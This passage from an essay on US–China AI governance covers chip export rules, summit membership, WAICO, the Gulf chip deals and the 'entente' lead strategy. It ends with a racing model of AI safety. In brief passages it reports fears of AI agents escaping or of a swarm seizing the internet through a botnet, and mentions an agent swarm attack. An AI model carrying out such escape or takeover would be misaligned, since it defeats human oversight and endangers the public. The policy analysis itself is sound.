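The bureau released a rule against such rentals on 16 November. It requires a supplier to get a licence if the supplier knows that its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will give a company headquartered in China more than 12 million units of computing power, measured as "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, or about 750 H100 or H200 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).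 Both figures can be right, since a more advanced chip counts for more units. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington thinks buyers are more likely to divert them.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. She had once led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). VOA cited a New York Times report that US authorities believe Chinese intelligence recruited her. China rejects that claim. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thinks the controversy drove the new rule.

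Beijing objected the next day. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said Washington kept "overstretching the concept of national security" to suppress China's high-tech industries, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the two presidents' consensus, in a statement carried by Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The ministry had similarly called American guidance against Huawei's Ascend chips an abuse of export controls to "restrain and suppress China", according to SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*.

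These ministries accuse Washington of using national security as a pretext. State media make the same accusation about AI safety. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, cites an op-ed claiming that the United States had conflated AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. The United States replies that the controls protect security and leave ordinary trade alone. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that the bureau said it wanted American technology to spread for legitimate commercial purposes, but not for uses that threaten national security.

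Each side is partly right. A data center that trains a chatbot can also train a system that picks out military targets, so a rule that keeps chips from the Chinese army will also hold back Chinese AI companies. But American officials say openly that they want to stay ahead. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, listed "protecting our technology advantages" among the parts of US strategy. Bessent went further in November 2026, calling the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If staying ahead counts as a safety measure, a Chinese official cannot easily tell an American safety proposal from an attempt to stay ahead. A proposal that also required the United States to give something up would be more convincing.

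### Copied models and closed access

Americans, for their part, accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A developer could do this by opening thousands of accounts with an American laboratory, asking its model millions of questions, and training its own model on the answers. Kimmel lists distillation among critics' complaints about working with Beijing.

An accusation of copying a model is hard to discuss in a safety dialogue. To prove it, the laboratory might have to reveal how it recognizes suspicious accounts, which would help the next copier avoid detection. American officials who expect copying will also be reluctant to explain how their companies train and test models. But the copies may lack the original model's safeguards, so the two governments have a safety reason to discuss them.

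The US government has also restricted the use of finished models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from public use. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, wrote in July that the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

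Chinese institutions had already missed one chance to use Mythos for defense. Anthropic gave organizations access through Project Glasswing so that they could protect their systems against attacks that Mythos had made possible. The project grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries but included no Chinese institutions, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request from a Chinese think tank. Anthropic had good reason to be careful with a model that could find unknown flaws in software, but the exclusion meant that foreign banks might be able to repair flaws that Chinese banks could not find.

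### The side behind and the side ahead

Even if the United States and China trusted each other's motives, they would want different limits. Suppose the best American model is nine months ahead of the best Chinese one. If both countries stopped training new models today, China would stay behind for as long as the freeze lasted. If they instead agreed on a capability ceiling somewhat above the current American level, American companies would reach it first and then have to wait while Chinese companies caught up. China would have reason to refuse the freeze, and the United States to refuse the ceiling, even if both thought an unlimited race was dangerous.

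China has behaved this way on nuclear arms, where its arsenal is much smaller than the American one. Kimmel thinks China is racing for parity rather than negotiating from a weaker position, and that this is a better parallel for AI than the arms control treaties people usually cite. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, whom Freeman and McFarland quote, argues that Beijing puts its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance and risk reduction, and keeps a high level of secrecy. A freeze would make China's inferiority permanent, and inspections might help an attacker find Chinese weapons.

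But a country needs only enough surviving warheads to retaliate, so China may eventually feel secure enough to negotiate. AI has no obvious level of capability that would provide similar security. A Chinese laboratory that caught up with its American competitors would probably try to overtake them, and Washington, rather than Beijing, would then have a reason to refuse a freeze.

Proposals from the country that is ahead in AI tend to reflect its lead. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Chris McGuire wants agreements that place "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. An American negotiator could defend that division as what the United States should get in return for slowing down while ahead, but a Chinese negotiator would see it as a way to keep China behind. If chip controls work, they make the disagreement worse, because with a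 wider gap China would lose more from a freeze and the United States would lose more from a common ceiling.

The United States and China can agree more easily on promises that don't affect the gap between them in AI. Keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands is one such promise, which helps explain why Biden and Xi could agree on it in Lima. Kimmel asked seven former US officials with experience of talks with China to rate twelve possible topics for an AI dialogue. They rated progress as more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix open-source software. Six people involved in AI safety or Track II work were more optimistic about nearly every topic. Kimmel found the participants mostly through his own contacts, so the poll is better evidence of how veterans of these talks think than of what China would accept.

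### What would change between two democracies

Two democracies would face the same choice between a freeze and a common ceiling, because the choice depends only on which country is ahead. American restrictions don't depend on how a country governs itself either, and some apply to democracies. The June order restricted foreign access in general, and the November rule added licence requirements for Brazil. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the new limit on rented computing power applies to companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo.

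Regime type had more to do with the 2022 US chip export controls. Human rights abuses were among the stated reasons, and an official quoted by DIGITIMES (2022) said that US technological leadership was "about values as well as innovation". If China were a democracy that respected human rights, that reason would no longer apply, but the military reason would remain for as long as the two countries were preparing to fight each other, perhaps over Taiwan.

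Democracies also suspend talks, as Blinken's cancelled visit shows. The unanswered calls seem more closely tied to the Chinese system, in which officials wait for the party leadership before they speak to foreigners. But the Soviet Union was also a one-party state, and Freeman and McFarland note that Moscow and Washington used their hotline dozens of times. They cite a possible explanation from Hu Bo of Peking University, that the Soviet Union was a military equal of the United States and China is not. If so, China might use its hotlines more as it grows stronger, even without a change of regime.

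Secrecy is harder to separate from regime type, because fewer people in an authoritarian state can safely expose a false official statement. Two democracies would still keep many of the same secrets, since any government hides military weaknesses and any company protects its models. But if an American official told Beijing that a laboratory had reported every serious incident, a journalist, a former employee or a congressional committee might show that this was false. Few people in China could safely do the same. A Chinese promise about AI therefore needs more evidence from outside the government than an equally sincere American one.

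Open politics also causes trouble. American newspapers and members of Congress pursued the chip scandal in public, and the bureau issued its new rule the day Trump left for Asia. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times that the rule reflected domestic pressure and struggles between departments. His view agrees with much of Doshi's account, although the two men otherwise have little in common politically. Congress could tighten the controls further whatever a president promises in Shenzhen. The House has already passed a bill on remote access, and senators want a say over chip licences.

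### Keeping safety apart from trade

MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of the safety talks, and so does McGuire, who favors stricter controls. Their best evidence is the 2024 Geneva meeting, which they think drifted into trade issues because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. They recommend that each side send both senior officials and technical experts. That should improve the discussion, but a Chinese delegation instructed to raise chips could still do so.

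Kimmel proposes leaving the dispute over export controls in the economic channels where officials already discuss it. That made sense when he wrote, before the September summit, but the AI dialogue has since begun in one of those channels, the trade talks.

November 2026 offers a better test of whether chip disputes can be kept separate from AI talks. On 17 November China threatened to retaliate against the new chip rule, and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* warned that the dispute might affect the coming AI dialogue. The two presidents still met two days later. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, and did not mention chips, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. In 2022, by contrast, China stopped talks on climate change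 over a visit to Taiwan.

Beijing may have had other reasons for restraint. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that China needed to stop export controls from escalating and that Trump was its best hope of doing so. The trade truce had also been extended only to 10 January 2027, as Ng noted, and retaliation could have ended it early. The AI dialogue may have survived because it was part of a larger bargain that China wanted to keep. If so, moving it to a separate forum could leave it less protected.

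Chip policy and the AI dialogue are also barely separate on the American side. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule. Bessent runs the Treasury and leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so Chinese officials can use the dialogue to complain about chips to someone whose department helped write the rule.

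## How the democratic label decides which governments are invited

The United States and China can talk to each other without anyone's permission, but a larger meeting on AI needs a rule about whom to invite. Governments have often based that rule on democracy or on "shared values".

### How values become an entry test

In June 2020, 14 countries and the European Union founded the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) to support the responsible development and use of AI. In their *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the founders promised AI consistent with human rights, fundamental freedoms and "our shared democratic values". Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, presented those values as a counter to China's use of AI. Yet V-Dem now classes two of the founders, India and Singapore, as electoral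 autocracies.

GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) described the partnership as grounded in the "like-mindedness" of its members. It set out a procedure for judging applicants' values, which the founders had not done. An applicant had to endorse the values in the Recommendation on AI of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies. The existing members then assessed how committed the applicant was to those values, and whether it promoted AI "grounded in human rights" at home and abroad. If anyone objected to an applicant, admission required a two-thirds vote of ministers. The same majority could expel a member that had acted against the shared values.

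GPAI partnered with the OECD in 2024 and now has 46 member countries plus the European Union. The membership conditions in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* are much the same, with a fee of 20,000 euros a year, but admission now requires a consensus of the members, so the United States alone could block China if it applied.

The wording of the OECD's values would probably not keep China out. In 2019 the G20, which includes China, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD text, including a line about respect for human rights and democratic values. Saudi Arabia is a member of GPAI, although Freedom House and V-Dem both put it in the same class as China, so the members can't have admitted it on the basis of free elections.

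The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began its own work on AI in Hiroshima in May 2023. Its leaders said they wanted trustworthy AI "in line with our shared democratic values". By October they had agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code for developers, under which organizations should not build or deploy advanced systems in ways that undermine democratic values. Other governments can support the process through a Friends Group, which the United Arab Emirates joined despite being a closed autocracy.

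The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, wrote a binding treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 to the Council's members and to the outside countries that had helped negotiate it, such as the United States and Japan. Any other country needs an invitation, which requires the unanimous consent of the countries that have already joined. China took no part in the negotiations, and the Council had expelled Russia in 2022. The treaty also lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, so even if every country joined, it would leave out much of what rival governments fear from each other.

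The United Nations does not require its members to be democracies. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Each country backed the other's resolution. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke et al., 2025) counts this mutual support among the precedents for further talks.

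In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve as individuals, with no more than two from any country. All member states can join the dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Iran made five proposals there, including a regional AI academy, according to Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO*.

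| Body | Who may take part | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI | Countries that adhere to the OECD's "shared values", promote AI "grounded in human rights" and win the consent of all members | China, Russia |
| G7 Hiroshima process | The seven members and the European Union, with a Friends Group for supporters | China, Russia |
| Council of Europe convention | Council members, countries that helped negotiate it, and countries that all parties agree to invite | China, Russia |
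| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states | Taiwan |

Even the UN rule leaves out Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, because the UN does not recognize it as a state. Beijing insists on this exclusion, although it objects when others exclude China.

### The invitation to Bletchley

In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called the first international summit on the dangers of frontier AI, at Bletchley Park in England. He wanted China to attend, which became awkward in September, when the public learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. The researcher denied it, and prosecutors dropped the case two years later. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed China's invitation that September, arguing that Britain could not protect its people from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading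 AI nations.

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him in October asking him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a tool for state control and national security, and could not be expected to keep to anything agreed at the summit. Other Conservative MPs had raised similar objections.

Truss was right that China sees AI as a means of state control, and that would be a good reason to keep it from writing rules for facial recognition. But it has little to do with whether a Chinese laboratory might lose control of a model that then hurts people in Britain. Her doubt that China would comply with an agreement is harder to answer, but it applies mainly to agreements under which signatories have to do something, and Sunak was planning a declaration of principle.

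In a speech a week before the summit, Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. He acknowledged that inviting China had not been the easy choice.

The Diplomat's *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China* describes how a Chinese vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, shared the stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, on 1 November. China then signed the Bletchley Declaration, together with the United States, the European Union and more than two dozen other countries. The signatories recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not, and agreed that such risks call for international cooperation. The declaration contained no limits on AI systems and no inspections, so China gave up nothing by signing, but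 it did accept in writing that frontier AI could be catastrophic. Six months later in Geneva, according to the Americans present, Chinese officials dismissed much the same worry as academic.

China took no part in the most practical agreement of the summit. On the second day, Sunak met the heads of AI companies and a smaller group of governments that he considered like-minded. They agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. The governments were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with the European Union.

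Britain in effect invited many governments to describe the danger but only a few to examine the models. Limiting the second group was sensible, because a government that tests a model learns how to get past its safeguards, and an adversary could use that knowledge. But the group included Singapore, so the criterion for joining was closer to being trusted with this work than to being a democracy.

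Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse were more hopeful in their article in The Diplomat. They argued that China was much more active on AI safety than many Western commentators supposed, and that governments should move from statements to joint measures. Some optimism is to be expected, since they work for Concordia AI, which promotes this kind of cooperation. They expected later summits to build on Bletchley, but China's participation in them was uneven.

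### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

In Seoul in May 2024, the same governments that were on Sunak's short list adopted a leaders' declaration in which they promised to protect democratic values, the rule of law and human rights. China attended the ministers' session the next day but did not sign the ministers' statement. However, the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed a set of voluntary safety commitments, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, including two from the United Arab Emirates.

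The Seoul meeting also led to a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models. The network began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out "safety", which the Trump administration had already removed from the American institute's name.

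China was not among the ten. It has since set up a body to represent it in talks with other countries' institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

The Paris summit of February 2025 reversed the positions at Seoul. China signed the final statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about the opportunities of AI rather than its safety, and warned other countries that partnering with authoritarian regimes would put their information infrastructure at risk. The rule for invitations had not changed since Bletchley, but the American government no longer supported the agenda.

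In New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and China were among the more than 80 signatories of a declaration that committed them to little. One of its voluntary projects was a charter for the "democratic diffusion" of AI. "Democratic" here means that many people and countries can get the technology, whatever their system of government, and China accepts that use of the word.

The 2023 summit at Bletchley and the 2026 summit in New Delhi both included the United States and China, but only the Bletchley declaration concentrated on catastrophic risk. By 2026 the subject had widened to development, skills and access, which made room for more countries and left less time to discuss dangerous models.

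### China's answer

Xi Jinping presented a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. It also asserts that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, regardless of its social system. The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports that the initiative also demands that states respect other countries' sovereignty when they supply AI abroad.

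These principles suit China, the country an ideological line would most obviously exclude. They would also protect any government that does not want foreigners asking how it uses AI on its own citizens. Neither motive makes the objection wrong. If the aim is to prevent accidents in the most capable systems, excluding one of the two main developers is a poor rule.

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed an organization to carry the idea further, along with an action plan on AI governance, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Its aim is for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended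 the signing and told a conference in Shanghai the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

Any state may join the agreement. Iran's state-aligned press stressed that it sets no conditions on political systems or values. Iran would not meet most such conditions. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Iran, Vietnam, Brunei, Sudan and Togo signed on 31 July.

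*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 WAICO members. They include Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Myanmar, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Malaysia, Ethiopia and Kenya. The list also includes Brazil and South Africa, which are democracies by any of the usual indices, so WAICO's members are not all autocracies. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to GPAI. Georgia joined WAICO less than two years after signing the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy.

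No G7 or EU country has signed up to Waico, China's new AI governance body (The Business Times, *Waico*). India, which belongs to GPAI and hosted the 2026 AI summit, also decided to stay out (Outlook Business, *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*).

By November WAICO had 38 founding members. On 9 November Xinhua reported that China had become the first to ratify the agreement and now wanted to get the organization running, with a focus on practical help for developing countries. Russia has also approved the agreement. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date of the Russian decree approving it, which may be a mix-up.

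According to SESEC, a council of members makes the decisions and a secretariat carries them out. The organization's three priorities are to train people and spread access to AI, to match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and to support the UN's work. The founding agreement also mentions reducing risks, but none of the three priorities involves testing models or warning of accidents. Most members could do little of either, because they have few or no frontier developers.

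Western critics focus on China's influence. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, describes WAICO as built to normalize an alternative to rights-based AI governance, and calls Serbia's membership a wake-up call for Europe. It also concedes that China's leadership in AI governance is still more an aspiration than a fact. SESEC leaves open whether an organization with no entry conditions will produce real pluralism or spread Chinese standards. A country that trains its officials in Shanghai and buys its systems from Chinese suppliers may adopt Chinese standards even if it never votes for them.

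In November 2026 China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join Waico, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. Beijing risked little by making the offer, since Washington was unlikely to accept. The offer lets Chinese diplomats say that their organization is open to Americans while GPAI has no Chinese member.

In response, the State Department drafted a letter asking partners to choose, The Next Web reported. The draft tells the 35 governments that had signed the department's AI Opportunity Statement to avoid "duplicative initiatives" because "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It names neither China nor WAICO, and officials had not sent it when the article appeared. The letter was meant to protect Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips and other materials for AI.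 The United Arab Emirates and Qatar joined that group within weeks.

### The Gulf as a test

The democratic label does not describe how countries are governed, since it does not exclude Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, and neither is a democracy.

During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the Emirates announced a plan for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts of power, as much as several large nuclear reactors produce. In November the Commerce Department approved sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips, which China could not buy, to two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each company could buy up to 35,000 of the chips or the equivalent.

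OpenAI announced a program called OpenAI for Countries two weeks before it unveiled its part in the Abu Dhabi campus, and the United Arab Emirates became the program's first partner. The program was for countries that wanted to build on "democratic AI rails" instead of authoritarian versions of the technology. OpenAI said democratic AI means that people are free to choose how they use AI, governments do not use it to amass control, and companies compete in a free market.

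The condition on government control is the relevant one here because the Emirati government does not let people vote it out and punishes those who criticize it. A data center with American chips can serve a hospital or a security ministry, so OpenAI would have to know who was using it and for what to be sure that its condition was being met. Building the campus does not make the Emirates more democratic, but OpenAI might reasonably reply that a contract gives it some say over how its models are used, and that it would have no say over the use of a Chinese competitor's models.

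Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a coalition of democracies should get ahead in AI. But in a 2025 memo to staff, he favored seeking investment from the Gulf, even though he said it would probably enrich dictators. He thought it hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

American officials defend the chip deals on security grounds. They argue that if the Gulf states could not buy from Nvidia, they would buy from Huawei, and China would gain the customers, the revenue and perhaps the data. Selling to the Gulf states also gives Washington bargaining power. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and the Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to its approvals in 2025. This is a fairly strong argument for limiting China's influence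 in the region, but it does not depend on how repressive the Emirates are.

Critics say that the democratic label depends on a country's alliances rather than its system of government, and the record mostly supports them. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in July 2026 that the United States had relaxed chip controls for the Emirates, which are not a democracy, after their support in the conflict with Iran. Neither the Emirates nor Saudi Arabia appears on SESEC's list of WAICO members, although their neighbor Oman does.

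Regime type still has some influence on which governments are invited. Most of Washington's close allies are democracies, and democratic governments may find it easier to trust one another with sensitive test results. But when regime type and alliance conflict, as they do in the Gulf, alliance has usually decided who is invited. "Countries aligned with the United States" would be a more accurate name for the group. It would appeal less to voters, but it would avoid implying to Chinese officials that the obstacle is their system of government rather than their country's rivalry with the United States.

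### Governments that deal with both sides

Some governments work with both China and the West. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* interprets Brazil's membership as a hedge, because Brazil is also writing an AI law modeled on the European Union's and still wants Western technology and money. Indonesia and Malaysia have joined WAICO while buying American chips. The November chip rule covers both countries, but apparently not to punish them for joining, since it also covers Singapore and Thailand, which are not on SESEC's list of members.

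American allies also talk to China separately. France and China issued a joint declaration on AI when Xi visited Paris in May 2024. It covered AI safety and helped prepare for China's attendance at the Paris summit, where China signed the summit's statement and the United States did not. Singapore began a regular dialogue with China on digital policy in 2024 while remaining in the network of AI safety institutes.

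Contacts between China and middle powers such as France and Singapore can help when Washington and Beijing are not speaking. A French or Singaporean official could pass on a question about an escaped AI agent without Washington or Beijing having to call first. These contacts can also help Beijing show that it is not isolated, and a middle power that depends on both countries for trade may prefer issuing a friendly statement to asking a difficult question. None of these middle powers can speak for OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory, so they would lack most of the facts needed for the messages they pass on.

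### Small groups and inclusive ones

Supporters of like-minded groups usually argue that such groups agree faster. The G7 produced a code of conduct for developers about five months after its first discussion at Hiroshima. UN members promised a scientific panel in September 2024, but the UN took nearly a year to settle the panel's terms and appointed the experts only in February 2026. The United States voted against the appointments.

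Shared values don't guarantee a quick or strong agreement, though. The Council of Europe's members and their democratic partners spent about two years on their convention, then let each country decide how far to apply it to private companies. Like-minded governments can also stop agreeing. The United States helped write the Bletchley and Seoul texts, but nine months after Seoul, under a different president, it refused to sign the Paris one.

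More importantly, the G7's quick agreement addressed only half of the problem, because its code of conduct does not cover laboratories in Beijing or Hangzhou. If the danger is that any developer's model could escape or help someone make a pathogen, careful Western developers can reduce the risk but not remove it.

WAICO has the opposite gap, because it includes China but covers no American laboratory. The UN includes both China and the United States, along with almost every other country. This gives its work more legitimacy with poorer states, which would suffer from an accident they had no part in causing. But with so many members, its discussions easily turn to access and development, which are serious subjects and more pressing for most governments. Ministers from countries such as Lesotho or Luxembourg also have no say in whether a frontier developer reports a break-in.

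For the narrower job of preventing frontier accidents, the countries that must be present are the ones whose companies train the most capable models, plus a few that can check those models. Neither shared values nor UN membership is a very good way to choose them. Bletchley came closest to this approach, because its hosts considered who created the risk before considering whom they liked, and kept the model testing for a smaller group. The same division could work again. Any arrangement for warnings would have to include China, whatever its system of government. The full results of dangerous-capability tests could stay within a smaller group, since a government that shared them would want to know who else might read them.

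## The argument that democracies should gain a lead first

Some people who think China must eventually join an agreement on AI want democracies to gain a large lead first and then bargain from strength. Max Tegmark, a physicist who opposes the idea, notes that Dario Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, call it the "entente", while others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

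The private names omit the entente strategy's reliance on Chinese cooperation after democracies gain the lead. A government that only wanted to beat China would not need that cooperation. Anders Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, supports the strategy and explains how it should work. Democracies would secure the lead, deter attacks with military AI, and share the technology's benefits with autocracies that refrain from aggression. AI would also help people get around censorship, and better-informed Chinese citizens would then bring about democratic reforms themselves.

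### Four premises

Two essays from 2024 gave the argument its best-known form: Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote both in order to criticize them. They are concerned with superintelligence in the older sense of AI far beyond human ability. The case for getting there first needs four premises:

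- Powerful AI gives the state that first holds it lasting dominance over the others.
- An authoritarian government would use that dominance worse than a democratic one.
- Democracies can gain a lead and keep it.
- A lead buys time for safety work, or power to bargain with the states behind.

The argument fails if any one of these assumptions is false. If AI changed armies as slowly as electricity did, the country in second place could catch up. If a democratic government would abuse the technology as badly as an authoritarian one, nobody else would have much reason to care who led. If rivals could copy every advance within weeks, democracies would only speed everyone up. And if a lead gave democracies neither time nor bargaining power, it would not reduce the danger of an accident.

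Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, and that those who had it would completely dominate those who did not. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union broke up and left the United States without an equal. Aschenbrenner hoped to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers" of the American constitution to guide how the winner used its power.

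### What Amodei kept and changed in 2026

Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he described as the start of a battle plan against the risks of AI. He had not softened on China. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) quotes him calling it the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and writing that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he still wanted democracies to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

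But he also said that democracies should never use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. He found autonomous weapons harder to judge, and worried mainly that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

By May, Amodei's company, Anthropic, was arguing that democracies had to lead in AI because whoever led could shape the rules for it. Anthropic thought democracies were already well ahead in computing power and mostly had to avoid squandering that advantage. Amodei published another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June. It called for compulsory outside tests of the most capable models and a government agency that could block the dangerous ones, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

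The larger change came in September, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the agents in the Hugging Face attack had shown what a determined swarm could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

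He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance. He thought that even an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

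So Amodei still wants a lead, but he now wants to use some of it for safety. In the same essay, he warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" and called for continued limits on chip sales, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He expected such measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, according to a quotation in *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), a version of a Global Times report published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. But he also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

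Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecommunications commentator quoted in the same report, called this contradictory. A state can restrict a rival's supplies and negotiate with it at the same time, so it isn't quite a contradiction. But Amodei is asking China to join a slowdown while American policy tries to keep it behind, and those are the terms on which China has most reason to refuse a freeze.

KPBS reported that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman accused Amodei of fearmongering, and that Trump described efforts to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. Amodei has since published a second part, which proposes principles for American legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

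### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model that helps show when a lead makes a race safer. In the model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each is tempted to save time by skimping on precautions.

Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

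A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each losing team, where *e* is enmity, or how much worse the team rates a rival's safe victory than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as the disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *D*. That would win it the race, with an expected value of about *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking therefore pays when

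*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can set its safety level as high as *D*/*e* without tempting the follower to cut corners and overtake. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' result, in which the leader's safety level is *D*/*e*, capped at 1.

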